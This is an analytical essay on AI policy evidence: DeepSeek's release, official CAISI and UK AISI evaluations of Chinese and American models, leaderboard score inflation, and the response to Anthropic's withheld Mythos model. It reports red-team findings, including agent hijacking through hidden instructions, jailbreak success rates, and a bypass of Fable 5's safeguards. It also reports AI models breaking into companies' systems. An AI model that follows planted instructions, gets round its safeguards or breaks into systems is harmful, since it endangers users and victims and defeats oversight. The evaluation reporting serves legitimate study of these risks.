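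By 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day and the company lost about $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The cost figure had been public for a month, but investors seem to have noticed it only once the app was popular and R1 had good scores. They feared that companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. That doesn't follow, because cheaper training also makes it worthwhile to train and use more AI. By July, Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion.

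### What governments did, and what they had already planned

On the day of the crash, President Trump called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call" for American industry and said a cheaper method would be a good thing. He had announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, six days earlier. That was only one day after R1 came out, so Stargate cannot have been a response to it.

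Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed banning DeepSeek from federal devices. Hawley and Senator Elizabeth Warren also called for tighter limits on chip exports. In April the administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then reversed the decision in July.

R1 was poor evidence about whether export controls worked. Supporters of the controls pointed out that DeepSeek had trained on H800s, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for him than money. Opponents replied that scarcity had pushed DeepSeek's engineers to use chips more efficiently. Both sides could explain a good Chinese model, so R1's release should not have changed either side's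 view much. An estimate of how many chips DeepSeek had, and what it could not do without more, would have been much more useful.

Other governments restricted the app, mostly because they worried about where users' data went. Italy's privacy regulator blocked it, Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads. These restrictions would have made sense even for a mediocre chatbot, so they are weak evidence of how capable officials thought R1 was.

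Spending announcements are more relevant evidence, but they too followed earlier plans. In February 2025 South Korea's acting president, Choi Sang-mok, promised to secure 10,000 advanced processors within the year for a national AI computing centre, which the government had announced in September 2024. Ten days after R1's release, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would build its own large models using a pool of more than 18,000 processors. In March 2024 India had approved the programme that paid for them, worth about $1.25 billion. R1 may have led both governments to move faster. It also gave Vaishnaw a reply to people who thought India's AI budget was too small. In the week of his announcement he cited DeepSeek's figure of roughly $5.5 million, treating the cost of one training run as the cost of developing a powerful model.

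### The first official test

Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to evaluate leading Chinese models. On 30 September CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

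Whether that is right depends on the task and on which American model is used for comparison. These are some of the scores, in per cent, that CAISI reprinted in December 2025 when it tested another Chinese model. GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI gives away the weights of gpt-oss, as DeepSeek does with its own models.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
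| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

DeepSeek scored far below GPT-5 at hacking but nearly matched it in general knowledge. It beat gpt-oss on four of these six benchmarks and on six of the eight that CAISI reprinted. A company that wanted to run a model on its own machines could reasonably have preferred DeepSeek, although gpt-oss is much smaller and so needs less hardware.

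CAISI's cost finding was about a single American model, one of OpenAI's smaller ones. That model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported this as higher costs "compared with leading U.S. models", a comparison CAISI had not made.

CAISI tested the security of agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a message. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

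The hijacking result matters more to a buyer because the victim is the person using the agent. The 94% figure matters less than it seems to, since anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Ticong (2025) noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models itself instead of using the company's own service. That is the right test for a business installing the weights, but it does not establish how safe DeepSeek's app was, because a company can add filters to a service.

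Critics called the report political. Eric Hartford, a developer who makes open models with their refusals removed, accused NIST of demonising DeepSeek and presenting ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national danger. The criticism is partly fair, because the government had ordered tests of "adversary" AI, and Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. It announced no matching test for official American narratives. But an agency can choose its questions for political reasons and still measure the answers honestly. CAISI's later reports offer a way to check, because a biased tester would be unlikely to publish results that favoured Chinese models.

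### Two months behind, or eight?

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the cost finding of the previous September. That July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks had worked on the model, which came from another Chinese company. CAISI's testers used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths questions because GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

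The V4 report also shows how much a model's apparent standing depends on who chooses the benchmarks. V4 was roughly level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but on CAISI's own suite it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its suite before seeing the results and included tests it had never published, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers to those.

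To turn many benchmarks into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 would solve half the time. To get the lag in months, CAISI looked up when the best American model had scored about the same as V4.

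Giving each model a single ability score is a big simplification. V4 was far closer to the American models at maths than at hacking, and CAISI weighted its five subjects equally. If it had given maths more weight and hacking less, the lag would have been shorter.

DeepSeek also claimed less for V4 than CAISI's comparison suggests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the company's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the best models. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore differed by a few months at most. Z.ai claimed more for GLM-5.2, placing it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test.

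### Choosing the best of 27

A developer can also choose among versions of its own model. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard of 2025, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers convert the votes into scores, on a scale where a model with a lead of D points should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of its contests. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of them.

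Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised a score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. But Meta had earned this score with an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The organisers said Meta's interpretation of their rules did not match what they expected of developers. They then added the version the public could download, which came 32nd.

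Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4.

Picking the best of 27 inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. Every score includes some luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and on which questions. Suppose luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. One version has only a 2.3% chance of being more than 20 points too high, but with 27 versions the chance that at least one will be is

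1 − 0.977^27 ≈ 47%.

On average, the top score is about two standard deviations, or 20 points, above the versions' true quality. With three versions the average excess would be 8 points, and with ten it would be 15. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of contests, but where the leading models have similar scores, an undeserved 20 points can raise a model several places.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a much larger figure. In its simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a 100-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance variation in a few thousand votes is far smaller, so most of the simulated gain must come from versions that voters would actually prefer.

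The leaderboard's operators made a similar point in their reply, comparing the simulation to assuming that all professional basketball players shoot equally well and that the best shooter is just lucky. They also argued that any developer may submit as many versions as it likes, and that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The basketball comparison is a good answer to the 100 points. It does not rule out the smaller effect, because the researchers also entered identical models on the real leaderboard and found that submitting several could still bring an advantage.

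New votes can correct a score that was inflated by luck. If a version's first 3,000 votes happen to put it 20 points too high and it then collects 9,000 more, the excess falls to about 5 points, because the lucky votes are now only a quarter of the total. But new votes would not have corrected Maverick's score, because users did prefer the experimental version's answers. The mistake was to assume that the version Meta released would please them as much, or that pleasing them showed skill at anything else.

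### Rankings as national standing

Rankings of models are easily read as rankings of countries. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) reported that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, citing Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm. It also said that the testing platform Artificial Analysis had placed several Chinese models near the top, and that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

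A gap in per cent means little without the list of tests behind it. CAISI's results for V4 and GPT-5.5 show how far the answer can move:

| Tests | GPT-5.5, average score | DeepSeek V4 Pro, average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three maths competitions | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| Hacking challenges and unpublished programming test | 75% | 38% | 37 points |

Both models had nearly full marks in maths, so those tests could no longer separate them. If an average gap includes many such tests, it will shrink towards zero whatever happens to the gap in frontier capabilities.

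Ranks have a further weakness when used to compare countries. A country's best model is the highest scorer among all its companies' entries, so, as with the 27 versions, a country with more entrants gets more chances at a lucky score. A high position on OpenRouter may also reflect a low price as much as ability. These weaknesses don't make China Daily's conclusion wrong. Chinese models had improved quickly, and CAISI itself had noticed that more Chinese companies were producing leading models. The rankings are decent evidence of this progress, but they are a weak basis for estimating how many months separate the two countries.

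American officials also draw overly broad conclusions from rankings. Lutnick summarized results from 19 benchmarks with the word "dominates." A November 2026 report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party was more careful. It described the spread of Chinese models through American business. To show that China was catching up, the committees' chairmen relied on NIST and on an American developer's tests of one specific ability, hacking.

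### The gap in late 2026

By then official testers were working much faster than they had with R1. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that the model had shaken financial markets, as R1 had. A week after the release, the British and US governments published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

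The testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 11. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In a second test, it had to write code exploiting 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of a target, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the 41. The testers warned that a real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Anyone who followed only the markets that week would have thought K3 was closer to the frontier than it was, at least in hacking.

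The next Chinese release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was stronger. Z.ai announced it on 14 August, and in September CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable model with public weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its researchers and CAISI agree that GLM-5.3 has advanced cyber capabilities.

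The House chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in hacking. Other measurements still put the gap close to six months. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If the gap is counted from August, those models are older than Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months for the slightly older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

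| Source | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| A Tsinghua University dean, in China Daily, October 2026 | Chinese models in general | 2–3 months |

The testers' figures agree fairly well, and the shortest estimate is the only one without a published test behind it. The best estimate for late 2026 is that Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months, probably closer to four for the newest models. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) asked why American companies, with so many more resources, could not pull away. In September, the Associated Press published *China closes AI technology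 gap with the U.S* (2026). Ten weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and an American crackdown on copying from US models could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

For security officials, what a freely available model can do may matter more than how many months it trails the best American model, because a bank's defences have to withstand the attacks it makes possible. The House report cites breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to press accounts, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models had trailed well behind the frontier on official tests of hacking, but one was apparently good enough for these attacks.

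That concern had already reached the White House. On the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. Such rules would also hamper defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, because the leading American models' safeguards made them refuse to help.

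## Claude Mythos: a withheld model, official tests and closed-door demonstrations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that only selected organisations would get it. Few people could therefore check the claim, whereas anyone could download DeepSeek's models and check the claims about them. Officials learned about Mythos mainly from Anthropic and in private briefings. AISI also tested the model and published its results, so the demonstration that members of Congress saw can be compared with measurements of a similar ability.

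### From a restricted release to an executive order

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell meet bank chiefs |
| April | After a White House briefing, Vice President JD Vance calls the heads of the biggest AI companies |
| May | Anthropic demonstrates Mythos to the House Committee on Homeland Security |
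| 21 May | President Trump calls off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity |
| 2 June | Trump signs a weaker version |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restriction |
| July | OpenAI confirms that its models hacked into another company |
| 4 August | The White House goes over its new testing framework with companies but does not plan to publish it |

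Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

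That same day, Bessent and Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* confirmed the meeting from its own sources. None of the flaws Anthropic had described was in a bank's own systems, although one browser flaw could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Because they met the bankers on the day of the announcement, the two officials can't have been relying on published tests. Their information probably came from the discussions Anthropic says it had been having with the government.

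A week later, Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". But the Financial Times reported that most European regulators had not been able to test the model (*Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, in The Irish Times). A bank executive who had not been able to test it either told the Financial Times, "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious."

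On his call with the company heads, Vance said that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through attacks that local governments weren't equipped to handle. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026) reports that a White House briefing had helped to alarm him. The administration then asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more companies. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Anthropic had planned to expand access from about 50 companies to 120.

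Anthropic's decision to withhold the model was a reason to believe its warning more than an ordinary launch claim, because a company that turns away customers loses money. But Anthropic also had something to gain. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was fighting that label in court. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. An official hostile to the company complained to Axios (*Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*) that "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". Anthropic would also have lost less money by withholding the model if it lacked the computing power to serve many customers, as the White House suspected and the company denied.

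By late May the White House had an executive order ready. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the leaked draft as about as mild as a serious response could be. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government early access to their most capable models so that it could find and fix vulnerable systems before release. About three hours before the signing ceremony, with some executives already flying to Washington, Trump called off the signing and told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned that morning to argue that voluntary review could become a licensing system.

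Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the main change was a cut in the early-access period from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the system voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory.

### What AISI measured

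AISI had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with challenges in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

These challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore also used two simulated networks. One was the 32-step company network on which the Chinese model Kimi K3 later averaged 17 steps. Mythos averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The other network, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial site. In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, in *How fast is autonomous AI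 cyber capability advancing?*

| Complete attacks | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | none | 3 of 10 | none |

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's reliability. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap as wide as three successes versus six would still appear more than a third of the time. The newer version's success at Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely. The ten attempts do show that the first version could sometimes carry out the whole attack without human help, which no earlier model had done.

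AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend, but AISI could not say by how much, because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time.

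AISI acknowledged that its simulations gave Mythos access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. They also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, as in the later test of Kimi K3. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but said it didn't know whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### The bank demonstration

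In May, members of the House Committee on Homeland Security saw one of the first live demonstrations of Mythos to Congress. The committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) records how its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, described the demonstration at a public event in late June. "They told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts", he said. By his account, the model did so and also fixed the flaw.

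The bank was presumably a mock-up, since emptying real accounts is a crime. Garbarino's account leaves out what defences the bank had, how much help the model received, whether an older model could have done the same, and whether any attempts failed. If the task was as hard for Mythos as AISI's company network was for the first version, a single live run would fail 70% of the time, but a presenter who started five runs would have at least one success to show about 83% of the time. There is no sign that Anthropic selected a run this way, but a member watching one successful run could not have known whether others had failed.

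The choice of a bank also made the demonstration more alarming than AISI's evidence justified. Large banks employ people to watch for intruders, and AISI had not tested Mythos against active defenders. Vance's concern about small-town institutions fits AISI's results better, because a rural hospital or water utility is more likely to have the kind of weakly defended network that Mythos could attack.

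Garbarino concluded that defenders needed access to models like Mythos before an attack came, and that they could not keep working "at human speed" against attackers working at "computer speed". The case for early access doesn't require much evidence, because a hospital benefits from finding flaws in its software before a criminal does, even if the model finds only some of them. The argument about speed is weaker, because finding a flaw does not repair it. Garbarino told the same audience that some utilities' systems might have flaws that nobody could fix.

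He wanted testing and guardrails, and thought federal law should be able to override state rules, but he did not treat the demonstration as a reason to slow AI down. Anthropic, which had chosen what to show him, was also promoting defensive access, so he and the company had drawn much the same lesson.

The committee seems to like learning about AI in private. In April a counterterrorism research centre had given it a closed-door demonstration of models without safeguards. Garbarino praised the committee's roundtables, which were not open hearings, for drawing good participation from both parties. Members may ask more basic questions when nobody is filming, and presenters can show things that would be unwise to broadcast. But no outside expert can point out what the presenters omitted. Unlike the White House officials who saw a box of test tubes in 2023, the members could also consult a government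 institute's own published measurements of the model.

### Had Anthropic exaggerated?

Sacks, the best-placed sceptic, said on his podcast that "people are treating this like some existential threat". He did not think it was one, as long as everyone used AI tools to strengthen their security. He accepted that Mythos could find flaws and was predicting how people would respond. Large technology companies probably would respond as he hoped, but Vance was worried about towns that had neither the staff nor the money to do so.

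The most widely cited technical criticism came from Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the piece of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight found it. On a subtler flaw, only one recovered the whole explanation. Fort argued that success depends more on the system around a model, which selects the code to examine and checks the results, than on the model itself. AISLE would gain if customers believed this, but others can easily repeat the experiment.

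The essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* replies that AISLE had told its models which code to examine and given them hints about the problem. This objection is serious because a large program can have hundreds of thousands of files, and choosing the right one is much of the work. Fort had acknowledged in his original post that the tests did not show small models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish.

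After Fort published, a reader gave one of the small models a repaired version of the code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models on the repaired code three times each, and they recognised it as safe in only 6 of 18 tries. At that rate, a search through 1,000 pieces of code containing one real flaw would raise more than 660 false alarms. The rate may be lower for ordinary code, which may be less confusing than code that somebody has just repaired. But a detector that nearly always reports a problem will also find nearly every real one, so the perfect score on the original code means much less than it first seemed to.

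In the comments on the essay, Fort replied that critics were confusing these toy experiments with what AISLE's full system had done. By the company's count, that system had found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, in over 30 software projects. This is a stronger argument than the small-model test, because the flaws were in real software and the developers had missed them. It shows that experts could already use earlier models to find serious flaws. Anthropic claimed that Mythos could do most of this work without the experts.

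Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) clarified the dispute by distinguishing finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means using the flaw to take control of a computer. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measured exploitation. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they looked at scores for an early version of Mythos and partly because the older tests were too easy to separate them.

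Epoch found the evidence on discovery harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was about 3.6 times the 2025 average. The increase may partly reflect spending rather than Mythos's ability, because Anthropic had just offered $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that its developers had already examined with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than those tools.

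The security firm XBOW also tested Mythos. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But Mythos was expensive, and XBOW often got equal or better results for less money by letting GPT-5.5 work for longer.

The sceptics were therefore right that AI could already find many flaws and that Mythos was not the only worrying model. But any who meant that little had changed were wrong, because a flaw becomes dangerous once somebody can exploit it, and Mythos was clearly better at exploiting flaws than other models. Defenders who once had weeks to install a patch would have less time.

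### The alarm in hindsight

Such abilities soon spread to other developers, as Anthropic had predicted in April. GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable, and GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, followed about five months after Mythos Preview. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing of dangerous capabilities, had said that Mythos would probably "look quite dumb" beside other models within a year. By July, the best American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on AISI's company network, up from 22 for the first version of Mythos.

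Real break-ins also began to provide evidence that AISI's simulations had not. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times. These four incidents show that AI models can break into working companies and not only into test networks, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed or how well the victims had defended themselves.

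The breaches at South Korean financial institutions that autumn are the closest match to what finance officials had feared, but the attacker reportedly used a weaker DeepSeek model. If so, withholding the most capable model would not have prevented the breaches.

The known incidents are still much smaller than the threat to the world's banking system that officials discussed in April. The warnings may have helped, since Anthropic's partners spent the spring repairing flaws, but nobody can tell how many attacks those repairs prevented. By October Anthropic was confident enough in its controls to offer its most capable models, at three levels of access, to security professionals who passed its checks.

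On this evidence, officials were right to take the announcement seriously and push for repairs, but wrong to concentrate on controlling one model. A rival company's model had similar abilities a few weeks later, and a free, downloadable model had them within a few months, so restricting Mythos could only gain a short time.

### How much did Mythos change policy?

In February 2025, Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Fifteen months later, the administration was drafting a plan to examine models before their release. Platformer attributed the change to Mythos. Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but CSIS, a Washington think tank, also traces the June order to Mythos.

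The text of the order supports them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) deals almost entirely with hacking. It tells agencies to help organisations "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get access to AI tools for cyber defence. Vance had given the company heads nearly the same list in April. The order also puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. The Treasury is an odd choice for cybersecurity, but it makes sense if Bessent had led the response to Mythos since the meeting with the banks.

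However, one of two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* said officials had been working on a testing framework before the release of Mythos caused a panic. Under that framework, the Pentagon would have tested models that federal, state and local governments planned to use. The June order covers the most capable models, whoever plans to use them, and offers the government access before their release. The source's account shows that officials already wanted to test AI, but not that they were already planning this order.

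President Biden's 2023 order had already required developers to report their safety tests, and CAISI already had testing agreements with AI companies. In early May, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and planned to study versions of their models with reduced safeguards (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). CSIS doubted that the new order would change much in practice, because most major AI developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

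OpenAI consulted the administration before previewing a version of GPT-5.5 built for cybersecurity, with abilities similar to those of Mythos. If Anthropic had said nothing in April, officials would probably have faced a similar problem within weeks. Mythos therefore seems to have determined the timing of the administration's response and its focus on hacking, but the general advance in AI made some response likely anyway.

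Politics shaped the final terms more than any measurement did. AISI's results did not change between 21 May, when Trump refused to sign, and 2 June, when he signed. In that time, Sacks and others argued for a shorter period of access. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had unsuccessfully asked for compulsory testing.

Congress was already examining AI before the May demonstration. A Homeland Security subcommittee had held a joint hearing on AI and cyberattacks in December 2025, where Graham of Anthropic testified, and Garbarino had opened an investigation of Chinese models in April. The bank demonstration clearly impressed him. But by July AI models had broken into real companies, which gave lawmakers another strong reason to act, so any law passed after that would be weak evidence that the demonstration had influenced them. When Garbarino's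 committee and the House China committee reported in November, they cited the South Korean breaches as well as test results.

### Two models switched off

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, an improved version of the model it had withheld, and Fable 5, a model for the general public with strong safeguards against hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model. The department used export law rather than the order Trump had signed ten days earlier, which stated that its testing provisions did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models worldwide.

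Someone had apparently shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that researchers had found a method that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, and that an American company had warned senior officials about it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, describing the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government had given Anthropic only spoken evidence, and its letter did not explain the specific concern.

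The disagreement is about how far a single success generalises. Demonstrating one bypass shows that a safeguard can fail, but not whether the method works for other requests or gives an attacker anything that a rival's model would not. Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguard was perfect, and it reported that testers, including AISI and the US government, had spent thousands of hours without finding a method that worked broadly. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the restriction did very little for security. But the company had an interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have known more than they told Anthropic.

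On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted American organisations from the rule on Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored Fable 5. Forlini writes that the government had worked with Anthropic on security in the meantime. The quick reversal could mean either that engineers fixed a real problem or that officials had overestimated a small one. A published evaluation of Fable's safeguards before and after the changes would help show which.

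### Tests that outsiders cannot check

The June order told agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and helps protect government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose whether to share such a model early, but Breaking Defense (2026) notes that they cannot opt out of the assessment. The order provides for sharing the result with them only "as appropriate", so they may not learn it.

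Officials have also kept the framework for early access secret, though they have not classified it. The Next Web reported that they finished it on time and would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that only participating companies will receive the details, which leaves allied governments unsure whether they might get early access to American models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

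There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Publishing a detailed hacking test could teach attackers, reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about, and let developers train their models on the answers. CAISI used unpublished tasks to prevent such training when it evaluated DeepSeek V4. But it still published the scores and described its method, so an agency can protect the questions without hiding everything else.

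Without at least that much, outsiders can't check some basic points:

- whether the simulated networks have defenders, which AISI's did not
- how many times the testers ran each model, and how often it failed
- whether the agency applies the same threshold to every company
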